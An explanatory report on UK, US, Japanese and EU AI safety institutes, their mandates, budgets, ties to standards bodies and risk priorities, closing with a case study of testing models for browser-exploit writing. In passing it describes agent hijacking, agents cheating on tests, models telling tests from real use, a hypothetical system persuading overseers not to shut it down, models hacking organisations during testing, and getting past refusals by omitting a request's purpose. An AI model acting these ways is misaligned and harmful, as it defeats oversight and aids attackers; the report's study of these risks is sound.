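# Government AI Safety Institutes: Their Mandates, Their Priorities and Their Relation to Standards Bodies

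## What AI safety institutes and standards bodies do

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and within a year seven jurisdictions had an institute or something close to one. Most institutes can advise companies but cannot give them orders. A standards body is an older kind of organisation whose members, often one national institution per country, agree on technical documents through a set procedure. Companies then follow those documents by choice, under a contract, or because a law gives them a reason to. The two kinds of organisation overlap in testing, since institutes devise ways to test AI models and standards bodies can turn a test method into a common rule.

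Names in this field change quickly. The UK institute began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

### Why governments wanted to test models themselves

Institutes test general-purpose AI models. A single model can write software, summarise a scientific paper and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs each did one job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers build these models. In pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, a web of simple numerical units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths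 of the connections between units. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers do not write the abilities of such a model by hand, so testers cannot identify them by reading its code and have to try the model out. A structured trial of this kind is called an evaluation. Its results depend on whether the tester has access to the model alone or to the full system built around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. Many systems also include filters that block harmful requests. A test of the model alone can find behaviour that these filters would stop, and a test of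 the full system can miss abilities that a person who got round the filters would find.

In 2023 the companies that made the leading AI models also ran most of the evaluations of them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, objected that these tests followed no common standard of quality and that outsiders could not verify the results. The announcement *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* likewise said that developers should not be "marking their own homework". The founding paper also argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests use very sensitive knowledge, and that a government needs to understand the technology to regulate it well.

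The national-security argument is strong for weapons and weaker elsewhere. A university can study whether a chatbot changes people's opinions without access to classified information, and a few non-profit groups were evaluating models before the institutes existed. Government testers face the same technical limits as everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The British institute's founding paper acknowledged some of these limits, saying that the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

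### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million in April 2023. In September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" being the usual word for the most capable models of the day. On 26 October the prime minister announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

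The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park opened six days later. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI (UK Government, 2023). On the second day, a smaller group met to work together on testing new models. According to *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, the group included ten countries, the EU and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. China was not in this group. In the statement's full text, also published by the UK Government, the participating governments said they planned to invest in public testing capability, "depending on their circumstances".

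The United States announced its institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Japan followed in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and the EU set up an AI Office with a safety unit, which the Atlantic Council counts alongside the new institutes. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), adopted at the second summit in May 2024, backed efforts "to create or expand" institutes. The ten countries that took part in the Bletchley testing session, along with the EU, also signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to an international network of institutes.

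The new bodies differed widely in how much funding they had and how secure it was. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, put British funding at £100 million, secured until 2030. The American institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and depended on Congress for each year's budget.

### What the first institutes had in common

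The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, published *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), and other writers have borrowed its description of the institutes. The paper groups the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave". All three were technical, with researchers at their centre. They were part of government, which probably helped them negotiate access to unreleased models. They concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, left the rest of AI policy to other departments, and had no regulatory powers.

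Araujo and colleagues argue that a small expert body with a narrow task can hire quickly and keep up with the technology, and that one without the power to punish companies avoids much of the procedure and political conflict that regulation brings. They also give the counterargument that an agency with both expertise and regulatory powers might write sounder rules. Their evidence is too limited to settle the matter, since it comes from three institutes that were all less than a year old.

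The institutes' work can be sorted into research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations are part of all three. Research includes the UK institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, and its studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards work includes the American institute's July 2024 draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models. Cooperation includes the AI summits, agreements with companies and foreign governments, and the first edition of the international AI safety report chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

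The scheme is useful, but institutes don't all fit it neatly. The UK institute's founding paper listed its functions as evaluations, research and information exchange, with no separate heading for standards. Japan's institute is harder to place because sources conflict. Araujo and colleagues report that it had ruled out doing research and development, while the Centre for Future Generations lists research and development as its only role.

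The EU AI Office fits the description least well, because it enforces a law. Variengien and Martinet (2024) note in *AI Safety Institutes* that it can request information from model providers and impose sanctions. The Centre for Future Generations concluded that the office is not an AI safety institute. The US centre, by contrast, still works by agreement. Its current NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of national security risks, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards.

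### What a technical standard is

People who write standards use the word "standard" more narrowly than most people do. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard may define terms, set out how an organisation should manage a process, specify a method of measurement, set a test that a product must pass, or enable devices to work together. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* takes these five types from earlier work by Fort. The institutes' evaluations are most relevant to standards for measurement and testing.

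Two organisations write most of the international standards that matter for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers nearly every field, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee, SC 42, that handles AI. Europe has three standards bodies: CEN for general matters, CENELEC for electrotechnical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national organisations, whereas companies can join ETSI directly. Most countries have a national body, such as BSI in Britain, which publishes national standards and votes in ISO.

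An ISO standard starts as a proposal, and the national bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on it. To pass, it needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them must actively support the project and nominate experts. A working group then drafts the text. Its members act as independent experts rather than national representatives, so the group is a natural place for an institute's researchers to contribute. The draft then returns to the committee, which revises it until it reaches consensus. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, only that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial point.

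All ISO members may then vote on the draft, over three months. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 participating members vote, of whom 21 approve (70 per cent) and nine object, and another 20 countries vote, of which four object. The first condition holds, but 13 of the 50 votes are negative (26 per cent), so the draft goes back to the committee. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore change the result. A final two-month vote follows under the same conditions, although a 2024 training text from Standards Norway explains that a committee can now skip it.

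Balloting alone takes eight months if all three votes are held, and drafting takes additional time. AI companies work faster. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. The need for consensus also limits what a standard contains. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) observes in *What are Standards?* that a standard contains what the group could agree on and may lack detail that some members wanted. For AI, this favours standards on terminology and management over standards that set limits on acceptable risk, because governments and companies disagree about those limits.

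### How a voluntary document gains force

Most standards are voluntary when they are published. JTC 1 describes its own as voluntary "on the whole" in its *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report v1.1* (2023). A contract can make a standard binding, as when a hospital requires its software supplier to meet one. A government can do the same through procurement, and where it is a large customer, its terms may change practice across a whole market.

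Governments can give a standard legal force in more than one way. Some make it compulsory. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* gives the example of Malaysia, which does this for 31 categories of household appliance. Others grant a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirement, though the maker may prove compliance another way. The EU grants this presumption for its harmonised standards.

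Even without such a rule, inspectors rely on standards when the law is vague. In *What you need to know about standards and the law*, BSI describes a British official who has to decide whether a toy is "safe". The statute does not spell out what that means, so the official consults the toy standard, and a toy that fails it will probably count as unsafe in law. The EU AI Act has similar gaps. Araujo and colleagues list "state of the art" evaluations and "adequate" cybersecurity among the duties of providers of general-purpose models, and someone has to work out what those words require.

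### Standards, guidance, codes and regulations

In standardisation, a "normative document" is any text that provides rules or guidelines, according to the Croatian Standards Institute's *Concepts, terms, definitions*. Normative documents on AI safety can look alike, but readers can often distinguish them by who approves them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

A regulation is a rule that a government makes under legal authority and that companies must obey. Japan's economy ministry (METI) explains in *Standards and Conformity Assessment* that World Trade Organization rules distinguish technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary.

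Government guidance is advice that a public agency issues on its own authority. The agency may ask for comments, but commenters have no vote. NIST, for example, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with other tools. Such guidance is not legally binding unless a statute or contract refers to it.

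A safety framework is a plan that a company writes, and can revise, for managing risk as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

A code of practice, in the EU's use of the term, sits between voluntary commitment and law. Many parties help prepare it, and companies choose whether to sign. Araujo and colleagues explained in 2024 that companies have an incentive to sign because those that don't must prove their compliance with the AI Act by other, more burdensome means. They also mistakenly call these codes harmonised standards. The AI Office oversees the drafting of the code, while the European standards bodies adopt standards under their own procedures.

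By the same test, much of the institutes' work that IAPS calls "standards" is guidance, or research that a standards body might later use. Araujo and colleagues themselves describe NIST's 2024 documents as "only the beginning of the standardization process".

The table shows who does what in late 2026.

| | Tests advanced models | Writes standards | Enforces rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | UK institute | BSI, which also votes in ISO | Sector regulators, under existing law; the UK institute has no such power |
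| US | US centre, under voluntary agreements | Industry-led standards organisations, with help from NIST | Other agencies, under the laws they administer; the US centre has no such power |
| EU | EU AI Office | CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | EU AI Office, for providers of general-purpose models |

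## How governments set and change an institute's mandate

An institute's mandate is the official account of its purpose, together with the money and powers it has to pursue it. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre has a founding statute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute, and the US Commerce Department announced the US centre. Later governments renamed both bodies, moved the UK institute to another department and rewrote the US centre's task list, all without a vote in either legislature. The two bodies' mandates come from speeches, press releases, web pages and budgets, which do not always change at the same time.

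### The instruments behind a mandate

A ministerial decision is the quickest way to set or change an institute's mandate. A British prime minister can create, merge or close departments without a vote in Parliament. Rishi Sunak did so in 2023 when he set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which later housed the institute. The institute existed about a week after he announced it. A successor can reverse such decisions just as quickly, and Andy Burnham closed DSIT in July 2026 when he appointed his first cabinet.

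An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds them, within the law, until a later president revokes it, which doesn't require Congress's approval. Joe Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST many tasks on safety and testing, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The US institute survived because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST, which has its own powers and duties from Congress, including work on AI measurement and voluntary standards under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

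A function list is an agency's published description of a body's tasks. Officials can change it by editing a web page, or leave it unchanged while the body takes on other work. It creates no legal rights. It is useful mainly as a record, because readers can compare versions to see whether a body's duties changed when its name did.

Budgets determine how much of a mandate a body can carry out. Congress votes on funding every year, so a small American body can disappear because its funding lapses, without anyone deciding to abolish it. British governments plan departmental spending several years ahead, which makes funding more secure, although a later government can reopen the plan.

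A statute is the hardest instrument to make and to undo, since repeal takes another vote of the legislature. It is also the usual way to require private companies to do something new, such as hand over a model before release. With the other instruments, a government can direct its own officials and spend its own money, but it can reach companies only through agreements, contracts or powers granted by an older statute. Statutes take a long time to pass, and legislators have to define terms such as "frontier model" in advance for a technology that changes every few months. They can also create a body by statute and then underfund it.

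### The UK institute before and after its change of name

The permanent institute that replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 started with three functions: evaluations, research and information exchange. Its priorities for evaluation included the effects of AI on society, such as biased outputs.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The government said in a press release that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work would not change.

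The institute's later description of itself mostly supports him. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was describing its work as testing leading systems before release, informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and advancing research into solutions, which are close to its three functions of 2023. Its examples of research areas included cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended), control, autonomy, "human influence" (the use of AI to change people's views) and the resilience of society as AI spreads. They did not include bias. The renaming therefore removed one subject and gave crime more weight, but left the institute's functions and much of its interest in society in place.

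### A new department

The institute has always been part of a government department, with no separate legal existence. It describes this as a way to combine the authority of government with the speed of a private company. The arrangement also exposes the institute to government reorganisations.

The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, describes how the government divided DSIT's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. It also describes a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet with its own AI Taskforce, a strategy group distinct from the testing taskforce of 2023. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a senior appointment at the institute, but the footer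 of the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT at the end of November.

Being close to the prime minister could give the institute more influence, but responsibility for AI is now more scattered. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that the business department took on AI adoption and frontier and emerging technologies, and the culture department took over the government's AI incubator. Ball found it unclear how much of this the AI minister would oversee day to day. A consultant who works with the government told Ball he expected to get nothing done before September or October while officials found out whom they worked for. This was one person's forecast from the first week, and the institute was testing new models again by October.

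### The October plans and the November letter

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced several measures against AI threats. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute will work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The plan followed cases in which frontier models had hacked organisations during testing. None of the institute's three functions of 2023 covered emergencies, so the plan moves the institute some way from studying risks towards helping to manage them.

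For the other measure, the government intends to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control and AI-powered attacks. Narayan said the changes would address the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and ensure that serious AI incidents could be properly reviewed. Many details were still undecided. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the value of compulsory reporting will depend on which organisations it covers and how the law defines "frontier" and "incident". Muncaster reports nothing to suggest that the amendments would give the institute itself a legal basis.

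On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent the prime minister a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read their warning to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process will go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current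 safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

A letter of advice creates no duties or powers, but this one shows how the institute interprets its mandate. Its directors chose to warn the prime minister about loss of control twenty-one months after ministers had put "Security" in its name and stressed the threats from criminals and weapons. The government published the letter within a day, which gives the advice more weight than a private briefing would have had.

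Burnham answered with four principles that he wants to take into Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should keep control of AI at every level. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check whether developers manage risks effectively, possibly from inside the companies. Governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while reducing its dangers. The institute could do the checking described in the third principle, but Burnham did not assign it that work or promise a law to support it.

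### The US centre's tasks under three names

When the Commerce Department announced the US institute during the Bletchley summit, it said the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute would also provide environments for researchers to evaluate emerging risks and address known impacts.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to impose standards, so the promise did not remove any legal duty from companies.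 The institute's tasks did change, as the table shows. The 2023 column comes from a short announcement and the other two from formal lists, so comparisons with 2023 are less exact than the comparison between the other two columns.

| Subject | Announcement, November 2023 | Function list, June 2025 | Function list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Security guidelines, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Same |
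| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention | No mention |
| Testing for risks | Test environments for researchers, covering emerging risks and known impacts | Voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Same |
| Foreign AI systems | No mention | Their capabilities and adoption, possible backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
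| Foreign regulation | No mention | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology | Same |
| Partners in standards work | No mention | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | NIST staff |

The June 2025 list turned the centre towards national security and competition with other countries. The centre was now to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among these examples, though they do not rule it out. The list no longer included the authentication of AI-generated content or "known impacts", a phrase broad enough to include discrimination.

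Some of the centre's daily work continued after it became CAISI. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) credited the centre with a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that an AI agent then follows. The centre had published that study in January 2025, five months before the change.

### New tasks from the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a set of more than 90 recommended policies. NIST counted over 25 that name it. Several fell to the centre or drew on its work:

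- build and maintain evaluations of AI risks to national security;
- test leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points;
- publish guidelines that help federal agencies run evaluations of their own;
- help write technical standards for high-security AI data centres, together with defence and intelligence agencies.

The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. This instruction applied to NIST as a whole, but it resembled the British decision on bias five months earlier.

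Some of these assignments gave detail to duties already on the June list, but others expanded the centre's work without changing that list or the centre's name. The first of the centre's five focus areas in the March 2026 slides was to support AI adoption throughout the American economy. NIST was also planning workshops on what holds back adoption in healthcare, education and finance, and wanted them to produce a roadmap of evaluation projects for the centre. The June list includes assessing the adoption of foreign AI systems but not promoting American ones at home.

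### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* said that the new term better captured the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, and that the department was updating its communications. The centre then took its present name, CAISSI.

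The government now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, though AI researchers usually reserve the word for systems that far exceed human abilities. The "commercial SI systems" that NIST now says the centre tests are the same kind of product as the "commercial AI systems" in the 2025 list. The new wording does not imply that the centre has begun to specialise in superhuman systems.

The two lists contain the same six tasks in the same order and in nearly the same words. Apart from the replacement of "AI" with "SI", the main difference is that the centre is now to work on standards with "NIST staff", where the earlier list named the Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST that leads its AI standards work. NIST gives no reason for the edit, which could reflect a reorganisation or a wish for shorter wording. The autumn change therefore affected the centre's name but not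 its tasks, unlike the June 2025 change, which affected both.

The list also leaves out how the centre fits into the government. In early November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

### Two budgets

The UK institute has £66 million per financial year and what it calls long-term resourcing commitments. The US centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget according to the Associated Press. That implies the British budget is worth around $80 million. The difference affects what each body can attempt. The UK institute employs more than 100 technical staff. If the US centre hired as many, its whole budget would come to less than $100,000 per person, and that would also have to cover computers, travel and administration.

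Institutes also have resources that these sums leave out. The UK institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The US centre can draw on colleagues elsewhere in NIST and leads a taskforce on national security testing whose members include the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from these agencies add knowledge that the centre could not afford to hire, but a body that depends on borrowed experts has less control over what they work on and when.

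The American figure has not risen since 2024/25, although Lutnick's list and the Action Plan have added to the centre's work. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### Proposals for a legal footing

British ministers have promised a statute before. In November 2024 Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that the government would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

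The committee, a group of MPs from three parties, praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. The MPs identified ten gaps in British arrangements, including no statutory powers of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. Filling those gaps would take legislation. The report, published on 18 November, was advice to the government and not a bill as of early December 2026.

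Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights focused on the harm that AI can do to equality, privacy and people's ability to obtain redress. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), observed in September that many regulators deal with parts of the subject but no single body coordinates them. The report called for a new law and, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain. This would establish AI oversight in law without necessarily changing the institute's own position.

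The government has not committed to either course. In a letter to the business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The closest thing to legislation is the planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the business committee is examining in an inquiry it opened in October.

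The committee acknowledged that a British statute would also have limits. American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. In 2026 the Trump administration temporarily blocked testers outside the United States from some frontier models, and a right of access in British law could not have overridden that decision. Such a right would be most useful against a company that wants to sell in Britain and that no foreign government has forbidden to give access.

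In 2024, committees in both houses of the US Congress approved bills that would have given the country's AI safety institute a basis in law. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have authorised the institute, and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have established a similar centre at NIST. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

A later proposal for a federal framework would rely on the centre to develop methods for evaluating severe risks, together with the companies whose models it measures. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised the proposal's timing. It argued that Congress can override state AI laws as soon as it passes an act, but the new federal system would take years to build, so companies could face neither in the meantime. It also argued that there are still no agreed methods for evaluating loss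 of control or even chemical and biological capability, and that the framework attaches evaluation, whistleblower and liability rules to "severe risk" without defining the term. Congress had not enacted the framework by early December 2026.

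## How institutes choose risks and why they work upstream of harm

Advanced AI could do more kinds of harm than any public body has the staff to study, so institutes have to choose. The UK institute and the US centre both publish their reasons for choosing, and both give priority to weapons and cyber-attacks. They differ on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or shut down an AI system, and on manipulation, where an AI system influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement.

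### The stated criteria

In *Our Research Agenda*, which covers its priorities for 2025, UK AISI says it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI capabilities make much worse. It also asks whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver the solutions.

These criteria exclude a loan-scoring program that discriminates against some applicants. It may harm many people, but it doesn't need a frontier model, and a financial regulator can already examine it. A model that helps a novice grow a dangerous virus meets every criterion. Cases in between require judgement, because the institute sets no threshold for "severe" and doesn't weight the criteria. The institute also keeps part of its programme unpublished because it is too sensitive, including work on dual-use science, the scientific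 skills that can serve both medicine and weapons. Outsiders can check whether a subject fits the criteria, but they can't tell why one subject received more staff than another.

The US centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that NIST does not define. On a broad reading, a risk is demonstrable if a test can show that a model is able to cause the harm. Some loss-of-control risks would then qualify, since the UK institute already tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers. On a narrow reading, someone must first show the harm happening in practice. Even biosecurity, one of NIST's own examples, would then be in doubt, because a test of biological knowledge measures what a model can explain, not whether anyone has made a weapon with its help. But even on the narrow reading, there is less reason to leave out loss of control than there once was, because frontier models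 have hacked organisations during testing.

### Where the two lists differ

| Subject | UK institute, agenda for 2025 | US centre, function list of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | "Cyber Misuse" | Cybersecurity |
| Biological and chemical weapons | "Dual-use Science" | Biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Other crime | "Criminal Misuse" | Absent |
| Loss of control | "Autonomous Systems" | Absent |
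| Manipulation by AI | "Human Influence" | Absent, though "malign foreign influence" overlaps with it |
| Effects of widespread use | "Societal Resilience" | Adoption of foreign systems only |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate heading | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and influence |

The British institute's heading "Autonomous Systems" covers both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The institute describes an AI system's ability to read people's intentions and manipulate them as a critical link in the "risk chain" for loss of control. A system that could deceive its overseers might, for example, persuade them not to shut it down.

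"Malign foreign influence" on the American list is narrower, covering what a foreign government might achieve through a foreign model, such as spreading its own account of events. It would not cover an American chatbot that talked its users into bad decisions. The EU's list of systemic risks, by contrast, includes both loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The centre also does some work that is not on its list. NIST reported in March 2026 that the centre had studied how AI agents cheat on tests to raise their scores, which bears on whether people can trust and oversee them. Since the autumn change of name, NIST has also published practices for preparing for incidents while developers train and evaluate models. Both projects would be useful to someone studying loss of control, though neither makes it a declared priority.

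### The chain from capability to harm

Harm from misuse usually depends on several conditions. A developer trains a model with a dangerous capability. Its safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters on its output, don't block that capability. Someone with bad intentions gets access to the model and deploys it, by connecting it to tools and giving it a task. Finally, the target's own defences fail. The chain therefore runs:

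capability → safeguards → access → deployment → harm

Work near the start of the chain is upstream, and work near the end is downstream. These terms describe where the institutes work, but the institutes have not agreed on them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses "upstream" more narrowly, for "precursor" skills, the basic abilities that a model would need before it acquired a hazardous one.

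Starting with the model has practical advantages. Millions of people may use it, so a fix by its developer can protect all of their potential victims, while a hospital that improves its defences protects only itself. The institutes also have agreements with developers, and other public bodies already supervise hospitals, banks and power companies. The weakness of upstream work is that harm depends on more than a model's capabilities. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but not how often anyone will try to use it that way or succeed. Critics of the institutes' priorities emphasise this limitation.

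The UK institute also does some work closer to where harm occurs. Its agenda includes tracking how businesses and individuals use AI, and its cyber researchers study how to strengthen the computer systems that attackers might target.

### A cyber-attack, step by step

Suppose a criminal group wants to break into a hospital's network through a flaw in a web browser. The browser's maker has published a fix, but the hospital has not installed it. The criminals ask an AI model to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the browser do what they want. The table shows what different organisations could do at each step.

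| Step | Institute | Standards body | Sector regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests whether the model can write exploits | Agrees a common test method | Usually has no power over the developer |
| Safeguards | Tries to get round them and tells the developer what worked | Agrees how to test and document them | Usually has no power over the developer |
| Access | Advises the developer and ministers before release | Agrees security practices for storing models and checking users | Can restrict which AI tools hospitals use, but not criminals' access |
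| Deployment | Tests attacks on simulated networks | Agrees how organisations should manage security | Can require hospitals to protect their networks |
| Harm | Explains to defenders what the model can do | Revises standards after incidents | Can investigate and order improvements |

Institutes often measure this capability with ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the test's 41 tasks, each built on a known flaw in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points on each task, depending on what the exploit does when it runs.

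Japan's institute tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with ExploitBench and published the results on 30 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that passes information to the model, mostly ones controlling how it handled the model's earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 under the same conditions, so the first run had made the more dangerous model look safer.

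The US centre's figure for GLM-5.3 was even higher, at about 9.8. But the centre counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers allowed one. A standards body could make such results easier to compare by specifying how many attempts a model gets and which settings testers must report.

The Japanese run cost an estimated $679 for all 41 tasks, or about $17 each, which would not deter many criminals. But the testers ran V8 on its own. In a real browser, criminals would also have to get past the sandbox, which confines the code that a web page runs.

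Safeguards might still stop criminals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that the US centre sent it, but it refused nothing on ten ExploitBench tasks. A criminal can leave out the purpose of a request, which then looks much like one from a security tester.

The next obstacle is access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a criminal's account, but Z.ai publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were out. People who run a model themselves can also remove its training to refuse.

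An institute can do most about access to a model before its weights are released. The US centre published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic. The weights had been out for about three weeks by then. The British and American bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A result at that stage can warn defenders and give the developer a reason to wait, although neither body could have ordered a delay.

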